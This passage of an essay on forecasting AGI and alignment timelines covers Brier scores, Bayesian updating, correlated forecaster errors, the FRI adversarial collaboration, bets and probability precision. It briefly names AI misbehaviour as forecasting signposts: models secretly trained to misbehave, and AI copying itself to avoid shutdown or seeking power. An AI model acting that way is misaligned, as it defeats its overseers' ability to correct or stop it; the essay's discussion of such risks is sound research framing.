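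At the review, the guesser can score the forecast for each signpost. If AI hasn't matched workers in 20 jobs, a person who gave that a 50% chance scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. The 10% forecast looks much better because its score is lower, but it was also riskier. If AI had matched workers in those jobs, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.81 and the 50% forecast would still have scored 0.25. On average, the 10% forecast does better only if the real chance is below 30%, and one outcome can't show whether it was. Scores from ten or twenty signposts would begin to show whether the guesser's probabilities are about right.

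The passage of time without AGI is also evidence. Suppose a reader thinks two views are equally likely to be right. The "soon" view puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 80%, and the "late" view puts it at 20%. The chance of reaching the end of 2036 without AGI is then 20% on the soon view and 80% on the late view. If that happens, the reader's belief in the soon view should fall from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%, and belief in the late view should rise to 80%.

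The change should begin well before the deadline. If the probability of AGI is spread evenly over the ten years under both views, the chance of no AGI by the halfway point is 60% under the soon view and 90% under the late view. After five years without AGI, belief in the soon view should have fallen from 50% to 40%. Someone who held the soon view and is just as sure of it in 2036 has either found strong new evidence or failed to account for the years without AGI.

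### How many opinions are in an average

Horowitz and Tetlock recommended comparing a forecast with the average of other people's. How much this helps depends on whether those people make the same mistakes. If *n* people's errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) people whose errors are independent. For twenty people whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 people.

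Suppose twenty forecasters are each typically wrong by 20 years. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be wrong by about 4.5 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they had read the same blog posts, their average would typically be wrong by about 14.5 years. Asking a thousand more people like them would barely help, because at that correlation the average of any number of forecasts is no more accurate than the average from two people who work from different evidence and make independent errors.

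This is a reason to collect dates before people discuss them, and to collect them from more than one community. It is consistent with the success of the Good Judgment Project's teams, whose members became more accurate individually by sharing information. The formula describes a separate benefit, which is what an average gains from including many people. A group can get both benefits if everyone writes down a forecast first, then discusses it and revises.

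The project's method of moving the average away from 50% also depends on whether forecasters have different information. If ten forecasters each have a different good reason to think an event likely, the combined evidence is stronger than any of them realises, so their average is too close to 50%. This doesn't apply if all ten have the same reason. People who forecast AGI mostly see the same charts and model releases, so there is little case for making their average more extreme.

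### Rewriting a date for alignment

A guess that alignment will be solved in 30 years also needs a precise resolution rule, but "solved" is much harder to define. No trial can yet show that an AI cleverer than people is safe, so the rule probably has to rely on what experts say. For example, the forecast could be "By the end of 2036, at least eight of ten named researchers, including four known critics of the AI companies, will agree in writing that a published method would keep an AI that is better than humans at all research under its operators' control." Anyone could check whether those researchers had signed. They could all be wrong, so this forecasts expert agreement, which is the closest thing to a solution that anyone could score by then.

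The record of famous conjectures gives a base rate of about 7% over ten years for a full theory of alignment. There is no good base rate for the engineering version, in which people build an AI they can trust to do alignment research, so the forecaster would have to say that and argue from particular results.

Useful signposts would concern problems that researchers are now stuck on. One might be that, by the end of 2028, an outside team correctly identifies as safe or unsafe at least nine of ten models, some of which the developer has secretly trained to misbehave. Another might be that two rival companies independently confirm that a method for supervising AI works on tasks with no clear right answer. A falling rate of misbehaviour on familiar tests would be a weaker signpost, because it might happen even if the methods would fail on much more capable models.

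The forecaster should also give a separate probability that alignment will be solved before superintelligence arrives. The dates are linked, so nobody can work out that probability from the medians of the two dates alone.

### Arguing with people who disagree

Even well-specified forecasts can differ widely. Tetlock has long recommended adversarial collaboration, in which rival camps agree on exactly what they disagree about, choose tests and say beforehand how much each side should change its mind. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for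 at least a million years.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. That small convergence wasn't all due to the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

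The groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more after such a finding, and the specialists would worry less without one. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 percentage points, from a starting gap of 22.7. The economic effects of AI in the next few years seemed even less likely to change anyone's mind about extinction.

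The worried group most wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Progress on alignment might therefore reassure the worried group without affecting the sceptics, who mostly hadn't been persuaded that there was a danger.

The two groups mostly agreed about when AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some of that gap may come from the wording. Ryan Greenblatt asked in a comment whether the question covered people who choose to follow AI advisers that really act in their interests.

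Eight weeks of careful argument showed where the sceptics and the worried group disagreed, but didn't produce one number that outsiders can adopt. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. A reader can ask which starting point fits AI better, but can't settle the disagreement by averaging the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%.

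### Bets

Both sides of a bet have to agree on a definition, and the odds someone accepts are some evidence of the probability they really assign. But bets work badly for long-range AI dates. In the 2010 LessWrong thread, anyone who won a bet on an early catastrophe would have been dead and unable to collect. A sceptic can get around this by paying first, for example by giving the pessimist $100 today in return for $200 in ten years if humanity survives.

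We still can't tell from the terms what the pessimist believes. If they value $200 in ten years as much as $200 today, they break even at a 50% chance of disaster. If they discount future money by 5% a year, they break even at about 19%. Doubling the money in ten years also amounts to an annual interest rate of 7.2%. If a bank will lend to them at 5%, the bank loan is a better deal, since they wouldn't have to repay it after a disaster either.

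Bets on good outcomes also have problems. Someone who bets on AGI by 2046 has to lock money away for 20 years and trust a stranger to pay, and the winnings may hardly matter if AGI makes everyone rich. A bet on alignment also needs a judge whom both sides will still trust once the outcome is known. Bets on milestones two years away avoid most of these problems, but they test only the forecast's near-term predictions.

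Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools bet their reputations instead of money. The schools would agree beforehand how far each should change its probabilities after a given result, and a public scorecard would show who had done so. The signpost table lists one side's commitments in such a bet. Someone who wrote that AI matching workers in 20 jobs would raise their probability from 20% to 50%, but stayed at 20% after it happened, would be expected to explain why.

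### Whether the numbers are too precise

Many people think it is misleading to put percentages on a question like this, because the result looks like a measurement. The calculation above, for example, turned several hunches into 19%. In 2007, America's National Intelligence Council explained that it used words because precise numbers would "imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asked what difference there was between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction.

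Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information, using 888,328 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. They rounded the percentages into a few broad bands, as an analyst does by writing "likely" or "with moderate confidence", and compared the accuracy before and after. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including with the seven bands that intelligence analysts use, so the finer distinctions did carry information. This happened even though rounding could have helped by toning down overconfident answers.

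Vague words also mislead readers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

The experiment used questions that mostly closed within months, so it can't show that the difference between 19% and 20% is meaningful for AGI by 2036, and that difference is almost certainly meaningless. Brier scores give a rough idea of how much precision is useful. If the right probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score gets worse by (*p* − *q*)². When the right probability is 20%, saying 25% worsens the expected score by 0.0025 and saying 50% worsens it by 0.09, 36 times as much. A forecaster can therefore round to the nearest 5% with almost no effect on the score, but shouldn't default to 50%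 when unsure.

Numbers mislead when people forget that the model behind them might be wrong. Slate Star Codex describes investment bankers who calculated, just before the 2007 financial crisis ruined their trading strategy, that it had a one in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year. Their mistake was to report the model's result as if the model could not be wrong. Someone who gets 2% from a model for forecasting AI that they only half trust should report a higher number if other models they take seriously give higher ones.

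A researcher who refuses to give a probability still has to choose between a five-year project and a thirty-year one, and that choice depends on how likely they think it is that they have thirty years. Slate Star Codex makes a similar point in reply to people who say AI is too uncertain for any probability at all, arguing that a bank loses the same dollars whether or not it could calculate the risk.
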